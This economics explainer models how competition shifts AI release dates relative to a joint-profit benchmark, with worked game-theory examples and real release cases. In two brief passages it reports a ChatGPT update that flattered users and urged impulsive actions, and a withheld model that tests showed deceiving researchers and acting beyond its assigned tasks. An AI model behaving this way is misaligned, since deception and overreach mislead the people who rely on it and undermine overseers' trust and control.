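# Racing to deploy risky AI: how competition shifts release dates away from the joint-profit optimum

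## When a single owner would release a risky system

Every developer of an AI system has to decide when to release it to users. Holding a system back leaves time for testing, but an unreleased system earns nothing. Releasing it brings in revenue and exposes its faults, which may turn out to be trivial or disastrous. Several companies now face this decision at the same time and sell to the same customers. Depending on the circumstances, competition between them can bring release dates forward, push them back or leave them unchanged. A "race to the bottom", in which each company releases a dangerous system because its rivals might do so first, is plausible but not guaranteed.

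An update to ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, shows the problem on a small scale. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update did well in automated evaluations and that the small sample of users who tried it beforehand liked it, though some expert testers thought its behaviour slightly off. OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, and it went ahead, completing the rollout on Friday 25 April 2025. By Sunday, ordinary use had made it clear that the chatbot flattered people, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. On Monday the company began to restore the old version, which took about a day.

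### Too early compared with what

OpenAI later described the launch as "the wrong call". That judgement relies heavily on hindsight. Luck affects how a release turns out, so the outcome alone doesn't show whether the firm was reckless or careful. Whether a date was too early depends on what the firm knew at the time and on whether another date had better prospects, which in turn depends on whose prospects are counted.

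To work out what competing firms will do, economists look for an equilibrium, a set of choices from which no firm gains by changing its own choice alone. Suppose two companies both plan to release in spring. If neither would earn more by moving to autumn while the other stays with spring, the two spring releases form an equilibrium. Two autumn releases may form another, in which case the outcome depends on what each company expects the other to do. Those expectations don't matter if each company has a dominant strategy, a choice that earns it more than the alternative whatever its rival does. Two companies in an equilibrium can both end up poorer than if they had agreed to do something else, even when each follows a dominant strategy.

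That possibility is why we need a second benchmark, the single-owner benchmark. It consists of the release dates that would maximise the companies' combined profit. An owner of both companies has no reason to take customers from one to benefit the other. If the competing companies release earlier than this owner would, rivalry is the cause.

The single owner still cares only about profit. The social optimum is the set of release dates that maximises total benefit minus total harm for everyone, and the owner's choice can differ from it even without competition. A monopolist that pays for only a tenth of the damage it does will take risks that are bad for everyone else. The share of damage the law makes a firm pay for therefore matters separately from the number of firms. Comparing competing firms directly with the social optimum combines the effects of competition and unpaid damage, so it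 can't show which one to address.

### One firm and two periods

*AI Safety and Competition*, a May 2026 working paper by the economists Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, begins with a developer that has no rivals. The developer does not know whether its system is safe, and the chance that it is unsafe is λ (lambda). There are two periods, say this year and next year. A safe system earns a profit of 1 in each period it is on the market, so all amounts are multiples of one period's profit. An unsafe system causes a catastrophe in the period of its release, which costs the firm L, its liability. The weight δ (delta) is how much the second period counts relative to the first. It equals 1 if both count the same and can exceed 1 if the second period represents a longer time.

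The firm can release in the first period, wait until the second, or never release. If it releases immediately, it learns by the end of the period whether the system is safe. It then keeps a safe system on the market and withdraws an unsafe one, so it incurs L only once. If it waits, it earns nothing in the first period but can test the system. The test detects an unsafe system with probability β (beta) and never flags a safe one, so a bad result proves that the system is unsafe, while a clean result only makes it more likely that the system is safe.

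In this example, a system has λ = 0.55, L = 1 and δ = 1. A 55 per cent chance of catastrophe is far higher than any company would admit to, but the example needs a risk above one half. When L is 1, the owner has a reason to hesitate only above that level, where the expected payoff from the first period alone is negative.

Releasing now brings the firm, on average over the possible outcomes, (1−λ) − λL in the first period. This is the immediate payoff, Es. Here it is 0.45 − 0.55, a loss of 0.10. In the second period only a safe system is still on the market, which adds δ(1−λ), or 0.45. The whole is

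(1−λ)(1+δ) − λL = 0.35.

Waiting brings nothing in the first period. In the second, the firm earns 1 if the system is safe and loses L if the system is unsafe and the test missed it, which happens with probability λ(1−β). The payoff from waiting is therefore

δ[(1−λ) − λ(1−β)L],

or zero if that amount is negative, since the firm can always decide never to release. With a test that catches nine unsafe systems in ten (β = 0.9), waiting is worth 0.45 − 0.055 = 0.395, and the owner waits. With one that catches seven in ten (β = 0.7), waiting is worth only 0.45 − 0.165 = 0.285, and the owner releases at once. The switch comes at β of about 0.82.

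### What a test reveals, and what release reveals

The value of waiting depends on how much a clean test should reassure the firm. Take a thousand systems like this one, of which 450 are safe and 550 unsafe. A test with β = 0.9 catches 495 of the unsafe systems and misses 55. All 450 safe systems pass, so 55 of the 505 that pass, or about 11 per cent, are unsafe. With β = 0.7, the test misses 165, and about 27 per cent of the systems that pass are unsafe. By Bayes' rule, a clean test lowers the probability of danger from λ to λ(1−β)/(1−βλ), which is zero only if the test is perfect.

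After a bad result, the chance of danger is 1 and release would be a certain loss. OpenAI was in roughly that position in September 2026, when it decided not to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar", as CBS News reported in *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. The company had been planning an October launch when internal tests showed the model trying to deceive researchers and acting beyond its assigned tasks, according to Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Andrea Baronchelli, a professor of complexity science, found it odd that anyone should debate the decision and compared it to a carmaker's choice about a vehicle whose brakes sometimes fail. The comparison suits a fault that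 the tests have found. It is less helpful for a system that has passed, since, as Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford pointed out in the same collection, testing cannot show everything a model might do in a new situation.

Release does show it, at least in this simple model, and that is why an owner might rationally put a losing bet on the market. Early release is an experiment. It spares the firm the second-period loss that it would risk by releasing the system in ignorance, an expected amount of λL, or 0.55 in the example. A test spares it only the part that the test catches, βλL. The difference in favour of release is (1−β)λL, weighted by δ because it arrives in the second period. Everything else in the comparison is the immediate payoff, so the advantage of releasing now over waiting comes down to

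Es + δ(1−β)λL.

In the example, the experiment costs 0.10. If β is 0.7, it yields extra information worth 0.165, so it is worthwhile. If β is 0.9, the extra information is worth only 0.055, and the owner does better to rely on the test. If the immediate payoff were positive, the owner would never wait, because releasing now would earn money and teach the firm more than a test could. For this reason, Choi and colleagues assume a negative immediate payoff for most of their analysis of competition.

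An owner who cares more about the future can be more willing to release a risky system. If δ = 2 in the example with the better test, so that the second period counts double, releasing now is worth 0.80 and waiting is worth 0.79. The owner, who previously preferred to test, now prefers to release. Releasing now is an experiment whose losses fall in the first period and whose gains fall in the second, so giving the second period more weight makes release more attractive.

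The argument makes the strong assumption that an unsafe system is certain to cause a catastrophe in the period of its release, so a first period without one proves that the system is safe. If a dangerous fault could lie dormant for years, a first period without a catastrophe would be much weaker evidence of safety, and early release would be less useful as an experiment but just as risky.

### The cutoffs

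Choi and colleagues use the same comparison to derive three limits on λ that matter for the owner's decision. Each is the level of risk at which the owner is indifferent between two options. The table gives their values for L = 1 and δ = 1.

| Cutoff | Formula | What it separates | β = 0.9 | β = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ1 | 1 / (1 + [1 − δ(1−β)]L) | Below it, releasing now beats testing first | 0.53 | 0.59 |
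| λ2 | 1 / (1 + (1−β)L) | Below it, release after a clean test is profitable | 0.91 | 0.77 |
| λd | (1+δ) / (1+δ+L) | Below it, releasing now beats never releasing | 0.67 | 0.67 |

A better test lowers λ1 and raises λ2, which widens the band of risks at which the owner tests first. With β = 0.9, the band runs from 0.53 to 0.91. With β = 0.7, it runs only from 0.59 to 0.77. The system with a risk of 0.55 is then below the band, so its owner no longer waits. Above λ2, the system is so likely to be unsafe that even a clean test leaves too much risk, and the owner never releases it.

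As the test gets worse, the band narrows until it vanishes at β* = δ/(1+δ), which is one half when the two periods count equally. At that point all three cutoffs coincide at 0.67. If the test is weaker than this, the owner doesn't use it, and releases at once if λ is below λd and otherwise never. Such a test isn't informative enough to justify the lost period at any level of risk. For example, with a test that catches only four unsafe systems in ten, releasing now is worth 0.20 and waiting is worth 0.04 at a risk of 0.60. At a risk of 0.70, both options have negative value.

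The availability of safety testing is therefore not enough to make a profit-seeking owner wait, even though testing is free in this model. The owner waits only if the test would teach it enough compared with what it would learn from its own customers.

### When release cannot be undone

The analysis so far has assumed that the owner can withdraw an unsafe system. The first catastrophe still causes a loss of L, and withdrawal only prevents another one. OpenAI could withdraw its April 2025 update because it ran the model on its own computers and could switch users back to the old one.

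Some releases cannot be reversed. In July 2025 OpenAI postponed an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anybody can download and run. Aidan Clark, OpenAI's head of research, explained, "This one can't be deprecated" (quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns*, 2025). Sam Altman, the chief executive, also stressed that the company could not retract the weights once they were out, according to the OECD's *OpenAI Delays Release of Open-Source AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2025).

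An owner who cannot withdraw a system cannot act on what an early release reveals, so the information has no value, as Choi and colleagues note. An unsafe system does its harm in both periods, and the payoff from releasing now falls to (1+δ)Es, which in the example is a loss of 0.20 instead of a gain of 0.35. Waiting is worth as much as before, since a system released in the second period has no later period in which to repeat the harm. The owner now waits with either test. Any test that catches more than about 18 per cent of unsafe systems makes waiting worthwhile, compared with 82 per cent when the owner could withdraw the system.

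The ability to withdraw a system also affects the release of less risky systems. At λ = 0.40, the immediate payoff is positive, and an owner who can withdraw the system releases it at once, which is worth 0.80, rather than wait for a test with β = 0.9, which is worth 0.56. If the release is final, releasing now is worth only 0.40, so the owner tests first. The economist Joshua Gans, whose work Choi and colleagues cite, similarly argues that whether society should delay adopting AI depends on how people learn about its harms and whether those harms are reversible.

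Companies also have options between full release and none. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists staged release to limited groups of users, access through controlled online services, and licences that prohibit harmful uses. OpenAI both delayed and staged the release of GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of the model it later withheld. In August 2026 it said it could not rule out that Astra had "critical" hacking abilities and expanded its testing, as Axios reported in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Early in September it released Astra to a limited set of organisations, with wider access to follow within days, and kept the strongest hacking capabilities for a small group of trusted testers. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that Astra was the first model OpenAI placed in its "critical" category.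 The extra time therefore ended in a restricted release, whereas the theoretical model allows only a clean result or a bad one.

A restricted release can be seen as a smaller experiment that brings in less revenue but puts less at risk. The order in which people get access can also matter. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) studies AI models that help both attackers and defenders of computer systems. If both sides receive the model at the same time, the defenders may gain nothing. Giving defenders access first gives them a protective lead, and the best length for this early access balances that gain against what the developer loses by delaying general release. The paper also observes that existing safety frameworks determine only whether a company may deploy a model and do not model the timing.

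### An owner of two systems

To isolate the effect of competition, Choi and colleagues add a second, identical firm with its own system. If both firms release their systems, they split the market and the resulting profit or loss equally. The two systems' risks may be related because different firms build on similar technology. The risk correlation ρ (rho) ranges from 0, where one system's safety is independent of the other's, to 1, where both are safe or both are unsafe.

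An owner of both firms could release both systems, one of them, or neither. Releasing one is never better than releasing both, because two systems with half the market each have the same expected first-period profit as one system with all of it, and the owner learns about both technologies instead of one. The two options tie if the risks are perfectly correlated or the test is perfect, because the second release then provides no extra information. This result assumes that an unsafe system with half the users does half the damage. The assumption fails for a system that could cause a full-scale disaster with few users, and releasing a second such system early would add to the danger.

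The owner therefore chooses whether to release both systems now or neither. If it releases both, its combined profit is the immediate payoff plus a second-period profit of 1 if at least one system has proved safe. An early firm's advantage over a late one does not affect this profit, because it only moves customers between firms with the same owner.

Waiting is less simple, because it matters who sees the test results. In the benchmark of Choi and colleagues, the firms coordinate only their first-period release decisions. Each firm keeps its test result private and decides alone in the second period whether to release. This is weaker than real common ownership, because a parent company would compare the two results, and if the systems are alike, a bad result for one is a warning about the other. The difference is as follows when λ = 0.55, L = 1, δ = 1 and β = 0.9.

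| Risks of the two systems | Release both now | Wait, results kept separate | Wait, results pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated (ρ = 0) | 0.5975 | 0.5905 | 0.5905 |
| Identical (ρ = 1) | 0.3500 | 0.3455 | 0.4445 |

Pooling test results adds nothing when the two systems' risks are unrelated, so the benchmark coincides with full ownership. Pooling does change the decision when the risks are identical. If both systems are unsafe and each test has a 10 per cent chance of missing the problem, the chance that at least one system passes is 19 per cent. Firms that keep their results separate run that risk, and their combined profit is slightly higher if they release immediately than if they wait. An owner that pools the results stops both systems if either test finds a problem. It releases an unsafe system only if both tests miss, a 1 per cent chance, so it clearly prefers to wait.

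The table shows the gap at its widest because it uses the paper's assumption that the two tests' errors are independent. Tests of near-identical systems might well miss the same faults. If they always did, waiting would be worth 0.395 with or without pooling, the same as for one firm, and the owner would wait in either case.

Pooling can only make waiting more attractive, and it doesn't help two firms that release at once, because their customers reveal the truth anyway. The joint-profit benchmark therefore favours early release more than a genuine merger would. By this benchmark, some of the competing firms' releases look efficient and some of their delays look excessive, even though a real single owner would have waited in both cases.

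## How a first-mover advantage makes rivals release too early

A firm that delays releasing an AI system gives up the profit it would have earned in the meantime. If it has a rival, it may lose more, because the rival can take its customers during the delay. Economists studied this problem long before AI companies faced it, usually for firms deciding when to adopt a new technology. They use the term "pre-emption" for acting early to get ahead of a competitor.

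Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler (2014), in *Clustering in N-Player Preemption Games*, describe firms deciding when to make an investment whose cost falls over time. A firm that has invested earns a steady profit, which shrinks when others invest too. A firm without rivals would wait until another month's delay would lose it more in profit than it saved in cost. Suppose this happens in December. If two rivals both plan to invest then, either can do better by moving to November, when it would pay slightly more but have the market to itself for a while. The other firm would then prefer October. Each move to an earlier date makes the investment more expensive, and the firms stop undercutting each other only when investing first is worth no more than investing second.

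Fudenberg and Tirole showed in *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology* (1985) that the threat of pre-emption leaves two competing firms with equal profits, because the cost of investing too soon offsets the leader's market advantage. But if the gain from pre-emption is small enough, both firms can adopt late, which maximizes their joint profit, and neither has a reason to adopt earlier.

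Risk makes waiting more valuable, so a race that cuts the wait short destroys more value. In *Information disclosure in preemption races*, Bobtcheff, Lévy and Mariotti (2025) study firms that are considering the same project without knowing whether it is good. Each firm watches for signs of failure and grows more confident the longer none appears. The first to invest pays the cost and takes the whole return if the project is good, and the others get nothing.

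For example, suppose two firms see each other's bad news immediately. The project has an even chance of being good, costs 0.7 and returns 1 if it succeeds. If it is bad, each firm discovers this at a rate of 0.8 a year. Partners who discounted future money at 10 per cent a year would wait 2.3 years, until they were about 98 per cent confident that the project was good, and it would be worth 0.11 to them. Rivals invest after a little more than six months, when their confidence reaches 70 per cent. At that point the investment only breaks even, so the rivals lose the whole value of waiting. They invest this early because a firm that waited longer would risk letting the other move first.

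A reward for the slower firm delays release. If that firm received 0.1 whenever the project was good, both firms would wait about nine months, until they were 78 per cent confident that the project was good. Each would then expect to earn 0.05 before discounting, the same amount it could get by letting the other go first.

People respond to this pressure, at least in the laboratory. In *Preemption Games* (Anderson, Friedman and Oprea, 2010), subjects chose when to seize an investment whose value fluctuated, and whoever moved first took the whole payoff. Competition drastically lowered the value at which they invested. In the working-paper version, 72 subjects were matched at random into 600 groups of three. Subjects faced no risk of a catastrophic loss, so the experiment doesn't show how much the fear of one would hold people back.

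*Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026) applies the same approach to AI in a preliminary model where systems improve with time in development, and finds that a stronger first-mover advantage makes firms release earlier. Choi and colleagues' model has two dates instead of continuous time, but it explicitly includes the danger of an unsafe system. The slower firm can also keep part of the market, so a race is possible but not inevitable.

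### Two firms with a perfect test

The effect of rivalry is easiest to see when the test catches every unsafe system (β = 1). Waiting then removes all the danger, and a firm learns nothing from an early release that it would not have learned from the test. For a single owner, the advantage of releasing now over waiting is only the immediate payoff, Es = (1−λ) − λL. If Es is negative, the owner waits, so any early release by rival firms is due to competition.

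Two systems can turn out in four ways. The Greek letter μ (mu) stands for the probability of each, with S for safe, N for unsafe and the firm's own system named first:

μSS = (1−λ)² + ρλ(1−λ)

μSN = μNS = λ(1−λ)(1−ρ)

μNN = λ² + ρλ(1−λ)

A higher risk correlation ρ doesn't make either system more dangerous by itself. With the risk of 0.55 from the earlier example, the probabilities are as follows.

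| Own system, rival's system | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, safe | 0.203 | 0.326 | 0.450 |
| Safe, unsafe | 0.248 | 0.124 | 0 |
| Unsafe, safe | 0.248 | 0.124 | 0 |
| Unsafe, unsafe | 0.303 | 0.426 | 0.550 |

If one firm releases a safe system in the first period and the other follows in the second, the early firm keeps a share k of the customers, which is more than one half, and the late firm gets 1−k. With k = 0.9, for instance, the late firm gets a tenth of the customers. Being first always helps in this model, but in real markets, according to *Quick or Persistent?* (2015), it is often unclear beforehand whether the first or the second firm will have the advantage.

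Suppose first that both firms wait. They earn nothing in the first period and test their systems. In the second period, a firm with a safe system gets half the market if its rival's system is also safe and all of it if the rival's system has failed its test. Each firm's expected profit, which we can call V, is

V = δ(½μSS + μSN).

If both firms release early, each serves half the customers in the first period and so receives half the immediate payoff, Es/2. Unsafe systems then leave the market, so the second period is the same as it would have been after two perfect tests and is again worth V to each firm.

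If only one firm releases early, it bears the whole of Es. In return, it has a head start in the second period, but this matters only if both systems are safe. In that case it has a share of k where it would otherwise have had one half. The expected value of this extra share is the pre-emption gain,

Ep = δμSS(k − ½).

The firm that waited loses exactly this amount. All four payoffs can now be written with V, Es and Ep.

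| | Rival releases early | Rival waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm releases early** | V + Es/2 | V + Es + Ep |
| **Firm waits** | V − Ep | V |

The two firms' combined profit is 2V if both wait and 2V + Es if one or both release early. The pre-emption gain cancels out of the total, so an owner of both firms would ignore it, but it can determine whether a competing firm releases early.

### What each firm gains by going early

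In the table, a firm gains Es + Ep by releasing early if its rival waits, and Es/2 + Ep (the difference between V + Es/2 and V − Ep) if its rival also releases early. The second amount is larger because Es is negative. A firm that releases alongside its rival has only half the customers, so it bears only half the expected first-period loss, but it would lose the same number of customers by waiting. Each firm's early release therefore makes early release more attractive to the other.

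Whether the firms race depends on how Ep compares with |Es|, the size of the expected loss. If Ep is greater than |Es|, releasing early is better whatever the rival does, so both firms race. If Ep lies between |Es|/2 and |Es|, releasing early is better only if the rival also releases early, so mutual racing and mutual waiting are both equilibria. If Ep is below |Es|/2, waiting is better whatever the rival does, so neither firm races. The result closely parallels the exception that Fudenberg and Tirole found, since joint waiting remains an equilibrium when the gain from pre-emption is small.

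The next table gives a worked example of each outcome. All three use λ = 0.55 and L = δ = 1, so the immediate payoff is −0.10.

| | ρ = 0.5, k = 0.9 | ρ = 0, k = 0.9 | ρ = 0, k = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-emption gain Ep | 0.131 | 0.081 | 0.041 |
| Each firm, both early | 0.237 | 0.299 | 0.299 |
| Each firm, both wait | 0.287 | 0.349 | 0.349 |
| Lone early releaser | 0.317 | 0.330 | 0.289 |
| Lone waiter | 0.156 | 0.268 | 0.308 |
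| Outcome | Both race | Depends on expectations | Both wait |

In the first column, a firm whose rival waits can raise its profit from 0.287 to 0.317 by releasing early. If the rival releases early, the firm earns 0.237 by also releasing early and 0.156 by waiting. Early release is a dominant strategy, so both firms choose it and each earns 0.237. If both had waited, each would have earned 0.287. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player's best choice leads to a worse result for both.

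The prospect of a 90 per cent market share tempts both firms to release early, but because they release at the same time, they split the market equally and share the first-period loss. Their combined profit falls from 0.574 to 0.474, a difference equal to |Es|. The chance that at least one of them releases an unsafe system is 67 per cent, although one period of testing would have prevented every such release.

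Even so, each firm does better than the 0.156 it would get by waiting while its rival released early. This is partly because the model has only two dates, so the firms can move their releases earlier only once. With continuous time, as in the older models, each could keep choosing a slightly earlier date than the other until being first was worth no more than being second.

The result also depends on the assumption that a firm with half the customers pays half the liability. If a catastrophe instead cost the system's maker the full L however few people used the system, a firm releasing alongside its rival would expect a first-period loss of 0.325, which is half the usual revenue minus the full expected liability. The pre-emption gain of 0.131 would not cover that loss, so a firm would wait if its rival released early. If its rival waited, the firm would still gain 0.031 by releasing early.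 Rivalry would therefore still cause a premature release, but by one firm instead of two.

### Races that depend on expectations

The second column of the table differs from the first only in the risk correlation, which is 0 instead of 0.5. A firm that expects its rival to wait now earns 0.349 by waiting and 0.330 by releasing early, so it waits. If it expects its rival to release early, it earns 0.299 by releasing early and 0.268 by waiting, so it releases early too. Either expectation proves correct if both firms hold it.

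Choi and colleagues call the bad outcome a race driven by the fear of missing out, a phrase common in discussions of AI investment. They quote Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, who used it in 2023 to describe the feeling that one had to be in generative AI for its own sake. In the model, it means more exactly that a firm fears being the only one to wait, which is reasonable if its rival is about to release.

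A firm need not be certain of this to join the race. Suppose it thinks that the rival will release early with probability q. Its expected gain from going early is then

Es + Ep + q|Es|/2,

which in the second column comes to −0.019 + 0.05q. This is positive once q exceeds 0.38. A firm that considers its rival more likely than not to wait may therefore still release early. As Ep approaches |Es|, the necessary probability falls to zero, and the race no longer depends on expectations at all. As Ep falls towards |Es|/2, the probability rises to one, and only a firm that is sure of its rival's early release would follow.

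Firms in the two kinds of race therefore respond differently to reassurance that a rival will wait. In the fear-of-missing-out race, a firm would wait if it knew for certain that its rival would. In the prisoner's dilemma, it would still gain 0.031 by releasing early, so it would do so and take the customers.

In the third column, the early firm's share is 0.7 instead of 0.9. This is still a first-mover advantage, but it is too small to outweigh the risk of releasing early. The pre-emption gain is now about 0.041, less than half of |Es|. Even a firm that is certain its rival will release early prefers to wait, because it earns 0.308 by waiting and 0.299 by also releasing early. The firm that waits also earns more than its early rival, which earns 0.289.

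A longer future can make firms race again. If the second period counts double (δ = 2), the pre-emption gain in the third column doubles to 0.081, and whether a firm races again depends on what it expects its rival to do. If the second period counts triple, the gain rises to 0.122 and both firms race whatever they expect. A single owner with a perfect test would wait in all these cases, because the loss from releasing early falls entirely in the first period. Firms that expect an early lead to last for many years therefore have more reason to race, even if they are patient.

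### Why similar systems strengthen the race

The pre-emption gain contains only one of the four probabilities, μSS, because a head start is useful only when both systems are safe. If the firm's own system is unsafe, the firm has no second-period business to protect. If the rival's system is unsafe, the perfect test keeps it off the market, and the firm gets every customer whether it released early or late.

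When the firm's own system is safe, the probability that the rival's is safe too is 1 − λ + ρλ. With λ = 0.55, this is 45 per cent for unrelated risks, 72.5 per cent for a correlation of 0.5 and 100 per cent for identical risks. A higher correlation therefore makes a successful firm more likely to face a successful competitor, but it leaves the expected loss from releasing early, |Es|, at 0.10, because it does not affect the danger of the firm's own system.

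The effect is visible in the size of the first-mover advantage needed to cause a race, again with λ = 0.55 and L = δ = 1.

| Risk correlation | Race possible if firms expect it | Race whatever firms expect |
|---|---|---|
| ρ = 0 | k above 0.75 | k above 0.99 |
| ρ = 0.5 | k above 0.65 | k above 0.81 |
| ρ = 1 | k above 0.61 | k above 0.72 |

With unrelated risks, early release is a dominant strategy only if the first firm keeps almost the whole market, but with identical risks a share of about 72 per cent is enough. Choi and colleagues conclude that a race to the bottom becomes more likely as AI systems grow more similar, since many derive from a few underlying models. Their conclusion does not depend on similar systems being more dangerous or their makers caring less about safety.

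However, this conclusion assumes a perfect test. When tests are imperfect, firms with similar systems can also learn from each other's releases, which gives them a reason to let a rival release first.

The model also leaves out a motive that companies often give for wanting to lead. In the model, a rival's unsafe system does the firm no harm and even leaves it with the whole market. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains that if a catastrophe hurt every firm, a developer that thought its own system safer than its rival's would have another reason to go first.

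### A rare but costly failure

A race can also arise when the risk of failure is well below 55 per cent but failure is very expensive. Suppose the chance of being unsafe is 5 per cent and a catastrophe costs the firm 25 times the profit a safe system earns in one period. The immediate payoff is then 0.95 − 1.25 = −0.30, so a single owner with a perfect test would wait.

With k = 0.9, ρ = 0.5 and δ = 1, both systems are safe with a probability of 0.926. The pre-emption gain is 0.37, which exceeds the expected loss, so early release is again a dominant strategy. Each firm earns 0.337 if both release early and 0.487 if both wait. If only one releases early, it earns 0.557 and the other earns 0.116. The race costs the two firms 0.30 of a possible combined profit of 0.97, nearly a third, compared with about a sixth in the first example.

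Each firm accounts for the danger by including an expected liability of more than a whole period's profit in its calculations, but still finds releasing early more profitable than being late. The firms accept a chance of about 7 per cent that at least one system is unsafe, although a test would have removed that risk.

Low risk strengthens the race for the same reason that similarity does. Both systems will probably be safe, so each firm expects a capable competitor in the second period and has more to gain from a head start. When risk is low, similarity makes little difference. The pre-emption gain is 0.361 if the risks are unrelated and 0.380 if they are identical, and either is enough for a race. Similarity matters most when a system is about as likely to be safe as unsafe. When failures are rare, the size of the first-mover advantage matters much more.

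The firms will also accept only a limited loss. Since μSS and k cannot exceed 1, the pre-emption gain is at most δ/2, or half a period's profit when the two periods count equally. If the expected first-period loss is greater than δ/2, early release cannot be a dominant strategy. If it is greater than δ, even a fear-of-missing-out race is impossible, so in this model a sufficiently large liability stops every race.

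### When the immediate payoff is positive

Competition also distorts nothing when the liability is small, but only because an owner of both firms would release early too. In the example with a 5 per cent risk, the immediate payoff is positive when L is below 19. Es and Ep are then both positive, so each firm gains by releasing early whatever its rival does. The combined profit also rises by Es, so the owner would choose the same dates as the rivals.

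As L rises with the other numbers unchanged, the outcome changes. Up to 19, the rivals release early, and so would the owner. Between 19 and about 26, the rivals still release early but the owner would wait, so the rivals are in a prisoner's dilemma. Between about 26 and 34, the rivals release early only if they expect each other to. Above 34, everybody waits.

Raising liability from 15 to 25 would therefore leave both release dates unchanged, but it would change the date that maximises joint profit. The same behaviour that matched the joint-profit benchmark would then count as a race to the bottom. So an early release by two competitors is not enough to show that competition caused it. One also has to know whether the release would have been expected to lose money in its first period, before counting any advantage over the rival.

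The rule that a positive immediate payoff leaves no distortion assumes that two competing firms share the market without cutting their prices. Choi and colleagues relax this assumption in an extension where profit per customer falls whenever both firms are selling. If the test is perfect, price competition weakens the incentive to release first, because the customers won by a head start are worth less and a lone early releaser's pre-emption gain falls in proportion to the profit per customer. With imperfect tests, however, they find a range of cases where a small fall in profits makes a race to the bottom more likely, because it reduces the joint benefit of early release by more than it reduces each firm's incentive to get ahead.

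Price cuts also create a distortion where there was none before. With a perfect test and a positive immediate payoff, an owner of both systems who controlled only their release dates would release one early and hold the other back to avoid price competition in the first period. Two rivals may both release early because neither wants to be the one that waits. Customers would benefit from the lower prices, which is one reason the most profitable dates for the firms may not be the best for everyone else.

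## When rivals wait for each other, and which distortion results

Real tests miss some faults, so a firm whose system resembles its rival's can learn about its own by watching what happens after the rival releases. If tests caught every unsafe system, the firm would have nothing to learn from that release. Watching puts nothing at risk, so each firm would like the other to go first, and both may wait even though they would earn more by releasing. Economists call this free-riding, because the firm that waits benefits from a risk that the other firm takes.

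*Asymmetric information, information externalities, and efficiency* (Hendricks and Kovenock, 1989) studies the same problem in oil drilling. Two firms hold neighbouring leases and have two periods in which to drill. Each has a private seismic survey, but only a well can settle whether there is oil, and both firms see the result. When the surveys look promising, the firms may drill too much, partly because neither knows what the other's survey found. When the prospects are marginal, they may drill too little, because the firm that drills pays for information its neighbour gets free. Each firm also takes the other's inactivity as a sign of a poor survey, so both may let their leases expire when the two surveys together would have justified a well.

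Hodgson (2024), in *Information Externalities, Free Riding, and Optimal Exploration in the UK Oil Industry*, estimated the loss from this kind of waiting, using data on British offshore wells drilled between 1964 and 1990. A firm had about a 64 per cent chance of seeing the result of a rival's well. In simulations, removing the incentive to free-ride brought exploration forward by about a year and a half and raised the industry's surplus by 52 per cent, so the firms were drilling later than was good for them as a group. But a firm that waited lost little, because a neighbour could not take the oil under its block, whereas an AI company that waits may lose its customers.

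Thijssen, Huisman and Kort (2003) combine the two forces in *The Effects of Information on Strategic Investment and Welfare*. Two firms consider a project that may be good or bad, and the first investment reveals which. Suppose a good project returns 10 to the first firm and 7 to the second, a bad one returns nothing, and investing costs 5. If the chance that the project is good is p, the first firm expects 10p − 5. The second invests only if the project has proved good, so it expects 2p. Going first is better when p is above 62.5 per cent. Below that, the firms are in a war of attrition, each holding out in the hope that the other will invest first. If enough good news arrives while they wait, the war of attrition turns into a race.

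Choi and colleagues find the same opposition in AI, where a firm can also test its own system while it waits, and the two firms' systems may be more or less similar.

### Two systems that are safe or unsafe together

The incentive to wait is strongest when the risk correlation ρ is 1, so that both systems are safe or both are unsafe. A firm that waits can then learn from its rival's release whether its own system is safe. If that release ends in a catastrophe, the waiting firm stays out of the market. Otherwise, it can release without risk, though it gets only a share 1−k of the customers.

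Consider a firm whose rival is going to wait. By releasing alone, it takes on the immediate payoff Es, which is negative, and wins the pre-emption gain Ep. It also prevents a later accident. If both firms had waited, each would have relied on its own test, and at least one of the two tests would have missed an unsafe system with probability 1−β². The expected liability from this is δ(1−β²)λL, and each firm would have borne half of it. The firm's gain from going first alone is therefore

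Es + Ep + ½δ(1−β²)λL,

while the gain to the two firms together is

Es + δ(1−β²)λL.

A firm that goes first takes customers worth Ep from its rival, but it also spares the rival an expected liability of ½δ(1−β²)λL. The firm is more eager to release than an owner of both firms would be if the customers are worth more than the liability, and less eager if they are worth less.

If the rival releases early, the firm will learn the truth whether or not it also releases early. Its gain from doing so is Es/2 + Ep, the same as with a perfect test.

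Setting each gain to zero gives the risk level below which early release is profitable. The table uses k = 0.6, a modest first-mover advantage, and L = δ = 1.

| Cutoff | Formula | Who releases early below it | β = 0.75 | β = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| λFOMO | [1 + (2k−1)δ] / [1 + (2k−1)δ + L] | A firm whose rival releases early | 0.545 | 0.545 |
| λPI | [1 + (k−½)δ] / [1 + (k−½)δ + ½(2−δ+β²δ)L] | A firm whose rival waits | 0.585 | 0.536 |
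| λJP | 1 / [1 + (1−δ+β²δ)L] | Two firms maximising their combined profit | 0.640 | 0.526 |

The labels stand for fear of missing out, pre-emption incentive and joint profit. Test precision doesn't affect λFOMO, because nobody needs a test once an identical system is on the market. A more precise test lowers the other two cutoffs, and λJP falls faster. All three cutoffs are equal at one precision, 1/√(2k) when δ = 1, or 0.913 in this example. The firms may release too late to maximize joint profit if the test is less precise than this, and too early if it is more precise.

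The next table takes one market from each side of that point.

| | λ = 0.62, β = 0.75 | λ = 0.53, β = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Each firm, both early | 0.070 | 0.205 |
| Each firm, both wait | 0.054 | 0.209 |
| Lone early releaser | −0.012 | 0.222 |
| Lone waiter | 0.152 | 0.188 |
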